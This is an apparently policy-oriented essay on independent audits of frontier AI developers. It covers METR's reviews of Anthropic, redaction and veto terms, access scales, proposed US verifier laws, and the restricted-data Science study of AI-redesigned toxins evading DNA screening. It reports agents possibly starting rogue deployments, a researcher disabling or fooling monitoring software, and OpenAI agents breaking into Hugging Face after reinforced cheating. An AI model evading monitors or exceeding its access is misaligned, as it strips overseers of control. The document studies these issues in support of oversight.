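Outsiders sometimes see what an unreleased model can do. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But the company chooses which achievements to show, and outsiders cannot tell from a published success what else the model can do.

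A reviewer of an internal model therefore needs much more of the company's own evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access to its systems similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

METR used this access to review the automation section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

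The public and private versions of the August report had given different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It called a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement may have been correct, but it left out how close Anthropic thought the speedup was to a factor of 2.

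Greater access did not let METR publish more of its reasons. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which accompanied the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot judge these interpretations for themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

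### Confidentiality and the right of veto

All three earlier reviews took place under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic read each one before publication. In 2025, METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information and would not ask to approve METR's conclusions. For the March and May reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could also veto publication. METR accepted this while the process was a pilot, and said it wanted future terms to cover only redactions.

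Anthropic did not use the veto, but a reviewer may still soften its criticism for fear of losing months of work to one. The May review is some evidence that METR did not soften its criticism, because METR said publicly that Anthropic's main evidence was inadequate and that one of Anthropic's sentences was wrong. METR was also free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

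Anthropic still had a veto after the pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote in October that Anthropic could block their review of a different part of the August report because it had engaged them before announcing the new access. They expected different terms in future. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement, which covers six METR staff.

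| METR review | Anthropic's rights before publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redaction and general veto | METR reworded one minor point about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor |
| May 2026 | Redaction and general veto | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Redaction and general veto | No redactions, but METR made small changes after feedback |
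| November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the accompanying assessment |

Anthropic no longer had a general veto in November, but it removed the most evidence then, presumably because METR had seen far more sensitive material. Readers know about these removals because METR kept the right to disclose them. METR could also say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it made a similar statement in its report on four AI companies earlier in the year.

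As another precaution, METR published two versions of each review in March and May. The first assessed Anthropic's text as METR had received it, and the second allowed for corrections that Anthropic had made or was expected to make. Without the first version, the miscounted survey answer might have disappeared from the record once Anthropic agreed to fix it.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

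Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's rules on redaction and external review. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

The policy allows Anthropic to redact a risk report to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for other reasons the policy does not list. Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so people who know the evidence can object if the public version is misleading.

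An external review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would have to conclude that the model could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

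The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a copy of the risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may not reveal confidential information, but the policy does not otherwise limit what they publish, and they may complain publicly about how Anthropic treated them. A general Anthropic veto over their reviews would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

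No report appears to have met both conditions so far. In February Anthropic judged its models to be below the automation threshold. In August it still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a review, but it had not used that power for the August report. METR's reviews therefore seem to have been voluntary.

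The compulsory rule's weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly places a model below the threshold, it does not have to let an outsider check that decision. The Trust could still step in, but it would need a reason to suspect a mistake. A simpler rule would require a review whenever a report is significantly redacted, whatever Anthropic believes its models can do.

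## METR's assessment of four companies and the case for adversarial audit

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic usually let the company block publication. In May 2026 METR released its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which none of the companies it covered could block. The report assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and lists what METR conceded to get their cooperation.

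### How the four-company assessment worked

The work began in February 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made some minor edits after hearing their comments.

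METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, so it can repeat the assessment on a schedule. It tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. A schedule suits models that a company doesn't release, because a review tied to public release would miss them.

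METR let any company leave silently before the company had approved the disclosure of non-public information. Since METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently read METR's criticisms and then withdraw. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company took part and left.

METR also left most redactions unmarked. It noted one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The text doesn't show where companies removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR states that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That helps readers decide whether to believe METR, but it doesn't help those who have a different question about the same companies.

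METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Most careful writers would cut such claims. METR's need for good working relationships with the companies is more worrying, because METR says it influenced both the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. Readers therefore learn little about which company had the weakest safeguards, and that company is under less pressure to improve them.

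A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is fair, but METR could not demand access. Fewer companies might have taken part if it had insisted on marking every redaction and naming every company that left.

### What would make an audit adversarial

An adversarial auditor works on the assumption that the company may be mistaken or may be hiding something. This does not imply that the company is dishonest, and financial auditors check the bank statements of honest firms too. The audit is adversarial if the auditor has powers that the company cannot take away when the findings turn out badly:

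- The auditor chooses the questions.
- The auditor sees raw records, such as transcripts and logs, as well as the company's summaries of them.
- The company cannot dismiss the auditor, or refuse to pay, because it dislikes the findings.
- The auditor can publish a disagreement without permission.

One strength of METR's four-company assessment is that METR chose which risk to study and ran its own tests on the models. A later investigation was much more restricted. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR published a review by three researchers. According to MINT Research, they spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, said that cheating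 had increased during a training run and was then reinforced. This may be the most useful information for preventing another incident, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

In its four-company assessment, METR read the models' reasoning but relied on the companies for much of the other evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning is likely to work, based partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. In 2025 Anthropic had given METR a reassuring answer to a closely related question and had to revise it when METR asked for details. An auditor with access to the training records could have checked such statements.

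METR came closest to full access at Anthropic. One of its researchers worked inside the company for some weeks, acted as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A review of documents probably could not have produced this result. But an Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise separately, and METR reports nothing like it at the other three companies.

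Donor support makes METR less dependent on the companies for money, but it still depends on them for access. The silent exit let any company end its part of the assessment unnoticed and for any reason, which gave each company much the same power as being able to dismiss its auditor.

METR gained most in its freedom to publish. It was free to reach conclusions that all four companies disliked, and it says the process gave it more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. The companies still controlled the non-public facts behind those conclusions, so where METR could not give its reasons, readers had to trust METR instead of the company. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

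Cooperation may work better than adversarial audit for finding honest mistakes. Staff who trust a reviewer volunteer problems, as Anthropic did when it told METR that one of its published experiments was flawed. But cooperation protects poorly against a company that has decided to conceal something, or whose staff have convinced themselves of a convenient answer. An auditor needs firm powers in those cases, and because a company that expects to fail is unlikely to grant them voluntarily, the case for adversarial audit is mostly a case for making audits compulsory.

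### Measuring access and assurance

Outside evaluations differ so much that "independently tested" conveys very little. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales to make the phrase more informative, one for what an evaluator was allowed to see and the other for how much confidence the result deserves.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. The time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

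Access to the model itself comes in three main levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to train the model further.

These grades matter most for claims that a model cannot do something. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a hazardous question once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of never seeing that answer. An evaluator with grey-box access can ask once and see that the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.001. An evaluator with white-box access can also train the model on similar questions to see whether the correct answer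 becomes common, as it might for an attacker who had stolen the model.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels. They match each level to a phrase in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the EU Code | Where it might be enough |
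|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade the confidence that an audit can support on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

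Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This limits what compulsory audits could achieve today. Even if a law stopped companies from dismissing their auditors, the auditors would still lack a dependable way to detect a determined and well-resourced deception.

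METR's four-company assessment does not fit neatly on either scale. METR had black-box access, which is AL1, but it received far more than minimal information, which suggests AL2. Its four-week assessment window was also generous by current standards. Its assurance level was probably between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR examined whole companies and used a lot of non-public information, but it relied partly on the companies' statements about themselves.

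The two scales can diverge much further. A company might give evaluators full access to a model's internals (AL3) but mislead them about whether its staff use that model or a stronger one. The evaluators would then have very little assurance about the company.

Companies may grant deeper access more readily if both sides can keep their secrets, as in the August 2026 pilot on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google hid the weights and some of its code from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads. AVERI hid its prompts and the model's answers, and gave Google only a confidential report. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that the processor signs a hash of the software it is running, so that both sides can check it is the software they approved. This check was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code,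 outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on which the check depends. Such a system assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. So the pilot did not prove that AVERI would have noticed if Google had cheated. Neither side published a score, so the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

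### Proposals for licensed verifiers

Two proposals in the US Congress would legally require outside assessment. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, summarised in the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require every large frontier developer to hire a private "independent verification organization". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these verifiers, who would judge whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophe were acceptable.

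In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier draft.

Neither proposal appears to have become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in early September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor, and there is no sign of a floor vote since.

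The bill still deserves attention because it would fix several weaknesses that METR admitted in its own process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a licensed verifier for any company that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The company could not opt out and would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessment would cover models that the company uses only internally.

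The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the text before officials saw it. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a description of each redaction and the reason for it. Officials could challenge a redaction they thought too broad, and the department could read the full text to settle the dispute.

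The bill is weaker on dismissal and publication. Each company would choose its own verifier, and the section on verifiers has no rule against replacing one for being too critical. The department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, which might close this gap. The company would also publish the public version. The bill gives the verifier no separate right to publish a dissent and exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. Officials would therefore be certain to see a disagreement, but the public would see only what was left after redaction.

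Access to records is also useful only if companies have kept them. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verifiers are truly independent. Anthropic's filtering lapse supports the point about records, because the company could look for misuse only in the transcripts it happened to have kept.

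Unlike the federal proposals, Illinois's SB 315 is already law. According to MINT Research, it was enacted in July and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft Great American AI Act includes a clause restricting the states for three years, which might interfere with such laws.

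Companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice must already give qualified outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. If Charnock and colleagues read the Code correctly, a company could give an evaluator black-box access and very little information and still call this "best practice". The duty may therefore require no more than many companies already do.

### Objections to compulsory audits

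There may be too few auditors who are both competent and independent. According to a summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI systems, outside evaluators often have few resources and little information about how companies develop their models. Many of the people who know how to get the best performance from frontier models learned how at the companies that make them. Brundage worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI. AVERI refuses money from frontier companies but accepts free use of models from six of them, including Google DeepMind, whose model it tested in August. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. These would protect independence but make any shortage of auditors worse for a few years.

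The FRONTIER Act would give companies at least a year to comply after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry.

The shortage of specialists matters less for some parts of an audit. Judging whether testers got the best out of a model on a biology task takes rare expertise, but ordinary auditors with technical support could do a lot of the simpler work, such as finding that one of 16 employees never answered a survey question, or sending a forbidden message to check that a filter is running. Both examples concern real errors at Anthropic. Specialists would then be free to test what models can do.

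Companies also fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator with grey-box access can sometimes work out parts of a model's design from its probabilities. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan an attack, and an honest one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

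These precautions seem adequate for most material. Anthropic's feedback platforms gave far more people access to unfiltered models than any audit would, so a dozen vetted auditors would add very little risk. But far fewer people see unreleased research or the details of weapons tests, so auditors should read those only in secure rooms. AVERI's method could protect test questions and model weights, but it can't replace interviews with staff or a search through a company's logs.

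Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime". A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would average about $3.3 billion a year in AI spending. If a team of 20 auditors cost $10 million a year, the audit would add about 0.3 per cent to that spending.

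Staff time and delays could be a greater burden than fees. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck in the double-blind pilot. Standard contracts would reduce some of the legal work. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer evaluations could interfere with release dates, but a company-wide assessment every six months need not delay any particular model's release.

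The hardest objection to answer is that audits will become a formality, a danger Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If companies choose their auditors, a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. Trahan's office argues that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator, which may be true, but they can also adapt to what their clients want. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for careless work would be the loss of a licence. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That requirement could be a strong deterrent, but the verifier would usually lose its licence only after the harm had occurred.

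Compliance audits, which Illinois will require, are especially easy to pass because they check only whether a company followed its own policy, and the company can write an undemanding one. When Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, a compliance auditor would have applied the new wording. The FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to judge whether the policy itself is adequate. But it defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so a verifier who wanted to please a client could defend almost any answer.

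Changing who picks the auditor would help more than tightening definitions. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested that companies could pay for audits without selecting the auditor, or contribute to a common fund. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Officials could also measure how reliable the audits are. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. The department could ask a second verifier to examine the same records without seeing the first one's conclusions. If paired verifiers often disagreed, the verdicts would depend more on the choice of verifier than on the evidence. The department could publish the rate of disagreement without revealing anything about the models.

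## The Science paper on redesigned toxins with restricted data

Scientists want to be able to repeat the work in a published paper. In October 2025, the journal *Science* published a study of AI-redesigned toxins under a compromise that let anyone read the paper but limited the most hazardous data and code to approved applicants. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, led the project. He writes in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to his team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

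### What the study tested

Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies and use it to make proteins. Many of these companies first screen each order with software that looks for similarities to the sequences of known toxins and viruses. AI design tools can weaken this check by rewriting much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Horvitz's team compared this to paraphrasing a sentence and called its work the Paraphrase Project.

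In October 2023 Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available tools to design thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested the variants on their screening systems. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the variants passed undetected.

A larger team then examined whether the problem went beyond ricin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 controlled toxins and ten viral proteins. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the team generated 76,080 sequences with three open-source tools and sent them to four developers of screening software.

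Nobody made any of these proteins. The team used software to predict each variant's shape, then scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original's. It treated variants that scored well on both as the most likely to work.

### Detection before and after the update

Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins. The software did much worse on the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23 per cent of them, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most of the developers updated their software, average detection was 72 per cent overall and about 97 per cent among the variants most likely to work.

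These last two figures describe different groups. Suppose a team designs 1,000 variants and uses a computer to predict that 200 of them are likely to work. If the screening software flags 194 of those 200 and 526 of the other 800, it has caught 97 per cent of the likely ones and 72 per cent of the total. The higher figure is more relevant to safety, but its value depends on how accurately the computer predicts which variants would work.

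Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) have since tested that judgement in the laboratory on harmless proteins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They found that a redesigned protein could have nearly the same predicted shape as the original and still lose its activity. They concluded that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Many of the variants the updated software missed may therefore be harmless, though tests on safe proteins cannot show how any particular toxin would behave.

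A working design would still be far from a weapon. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He adds that the study did not consider whether anyone could feasibly make the redesigned proteins.

The paper is most convincing on the original weakness, because the developers saw their own products fail and had little reason to exaggerate that. The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because it depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the software. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author, said on the podcast that the design tools the team had used were already two years old. He wanted someone to repeat the study every six months.

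### Two years of deciding what to publish

The team treated the discovery like a software flaw and arranged a fix before telling the public. Wittmann recalled on the podcast that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The wider confidential effort took ten months, and in about July 2024 the team briefed an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations. Deciding what to publish, and how, took one and a half to two years.

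The experts the team consulted disagreed, which was part of the difficulty. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Diggans said that reviewers' opinions reflected their own tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious could have outsized influence because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

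*Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study. Horvitz recalled that the peer reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. The team then proposed controlled access, and the journal accepted the proposal. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author, said the final paper contains a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint.

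Neither Horvitz nor The Tech mentions whether the reviewers or editors examined the restricted files themselves or only the paper.

### How researchers apply for the restricted material

To decide what to restrict, the authors asked whether releasing each item would help an attacker more than the tools and information already in public did. Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material on the podcast:

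- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software flagged
- the code for the whole process, which would save an attacker the work of assembling it

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material and manages access to it. An application goes through several steps:

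1. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. If the committee approves, the applicant signs an agreement on how they may use the material. The terms depend on what they asked for and include a duty of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS releases the data or code.

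Alexanian said that most people with a good reason should be able to get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation can take over. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has subsided. For example, if future screening software could predict what a protein does, a list of variants that had fooled older software would be much less useful to an attacker.

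### Who can repeat the work

An approved researcher with access to all three tiers could rerun the design process and recalculate the detection rates from the recorded flags. To check the flags themselves, the researcher would also need the original and updated versions of the screening software. At least some of that software is commercial, and IBBIS may not be able to supply it. Full reproduction therefore depends on the software's developers as well as the committee.

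Replication may be easier because the design tools are public. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that people with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included. An honest specialist could therefore test the main claim with new sequences and a cooperative screening company, without applying to IBBIS. The same reasoning implies that the restrictions mainly deny a shortcut to less skilled people and would not stop an expert attacker.

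Journalists, amateurs and most of the public probably cannot get the files. A critic approved for access could say that a detection rate was wrong but, if the confidentiality terms cover the sequences, could not show readers the evidence.

Two follow-up studies have extended the work, but neither is an independent reproduction. Ikonomova and her co-authors, who included Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans from the *Science* paper, asked a new question, whether redesigned proteins keep working. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), written by the *Science* paper's full team of 12 and one newcomer, tested whether the updated software would still recognise redesigned genes if a customer ordered them in pieces. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. The other two had weak first results, one because it raised too many false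 alarms, but newer versions did better.

The 2026 study started with 5,505 sequences. Apart from the natural originals, it used only variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged in full-length form. That was sensible for a study of fragments, but readers can learn little from it about the variants that most of the tools missed in the first study. IBBIS controls access to this study's supplementary data too, and the paper identifies the developers only as Providers 1 to 4, so a DNA company can learn that the tools differ considerably but not which one to buy.

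A reanalysis by people unconnected to the authors would be the best evidence that the scheme supports reproduction. IBBIS could also report how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long decisions take.

### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

A year earlier, a paper that offered no such route had caused a dispute at another journal. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature*'s policy required authors to make their code promptly available, but the journal let DeepMind withhold it. In an opinion piece for Undark, *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, the doctoral student Bryce Johnson objected that no third party had verified the results.

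Ten scientists wrote to *Nature* that the level of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website but not a scientific paper. More than 1,000 people had signed their letter by 28 May. The journal replied in an editorial that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies promotes verification and that its editors may decide whether authors must release all their code.

DeepMind and *Nature* gave different reasons for withholding the code. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, said DeepMind had to protect the commercial drug research of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to tell reporters that the reason was biosecurity and ethics. Johnson found no explicit statement from DeepMind that biosecurity was a reason. He pointed out that DeepMind had published the code for an earlier model, AlphaMissense, and withheld other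 parts of that model to prevent unsafe uses.

After the protest, Kohli promised academics would be able to download the model within six months. DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use, and academics could apply for the trained weights. The release makes it hard to believe the code had been too dangerous to publish in May, although restricting access to the weights is consistent with some concern about misuse.

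The toxin paper, by contrast, stated its security reason openly, specified which files were restricted and gave readers a way to apply for them. Readers could then judge whether the restriction fitted the risk, which *Nature*'s readers could not do while the company and the editor disagreed about the purpose of the restriction there.

### Objections to the gatekeepers

A committee that checks affiliations may favour established laboratories. An applicant from a well-known university is easy to verify, whereas someone at a small institute or between jobs has more to explain. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors whom Horvitz thanks for accepting the scheme, raised the issue of fairness at the National Academies workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help develop such rules. IBBIS does accept a good explanation in place of an affiliation, and it has to give reasons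 for refusing, which makes arbitrary refusals harder. But a rejected applicant who replies is apparently asking the same organisation to reconsider.

The authors also helped design the programme that controls access to the data. AIChE calls IBBIS a "neutral third party", but Alexanian is its technical lead as well as an author of the paper, and Microsoft, which employs Horvitz and Wittmann, endowed the programme. IBBIS could therefore have to decide whether to give data to someone who hopes to prove its own technical lead wrong. Nothing suggests that it has treated a critic unfairly. The authors' involvement is also useful, because they know better than anyone which files are hazardous. They could keep advising on that while people with no connection to the paper decided on applications and appeals.

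Few research groups could copy the arrangement without help. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, said at the workshop that managed access would require a lot of money that academics and small start-ups don't have, and that governments should help pay. A shared service would reduce each group's costs, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with others who hold hazardous data.

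Slow approvals under strict regulation could also delay legitimate work such as vaccine development, according to Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig, quoted in heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The toxin study largely avoided this problem because developers of screening software, who needed the sequences most urgently, had them long before publication. In an epidemic, however, nobody could list in advance all the laboratories that would need the data.

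Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued at the workshop that scientists should publish openly unless they have a very specific need for controls. Someone must still judge that need, and Diggans's experience suggests that a panel's most cautious member may end up deciding. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, described a partial remedy. The company asked its outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily.

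## Conference and journal rules for papers with withheld evidence

Horvitz's team and the editors of *Science* arranged managed access for a single paper. But most AI research appears at conferences, where volunteers have a few weeks to review each paper and little chance to negotiate with its authors. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). Conferences therefore depend on standing rules, and the rules for 2026 barely cover evidence that is too dangerous to publish.

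### What authors must release

NeurIPS does not require main-track authors to release code. In its paper checklist guidelines, NeurIPS asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. If a model is closed, other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". But authors may refuse to share code "because the code is proprietary", and a properly justified refusal is generally not grounds for rejection.

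The rules leave a lot to reviewers' judgment. If a company submits a paper about a model that only its own staff can use, a strict reviewer could object that outsiders have no way to verify the results, while a lenient one could accept a sentence citing security as the reason for restricting access.

NeurIPS is stricter in its Evaluations & Datasets track, which covers research on how to test AI systems. Authors must give reviewers any new dataset when they submit the paper, and must also provide the code if their main contribution is a tool such as a benchmark suite. The data and code must be public by the deadline for the final version. NeurIPS warns in its call for papers that "non-compliance justifies the desk rejection of the paper", which means rejection without review. A paper presenting a harmless new benchmark in this track therefore faces stricter rules than a main-track paper reporting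 a secret test of an AI system's weapons capabilities.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) encourages authors to submit code and tells them that "reproducibility of results and easy availability of code will be taken into account" in its decisions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) invites a reproducibility statement that points readers to code, proofs or descriptions of data. The statement was optional for 2026 and remains optional for 2027.

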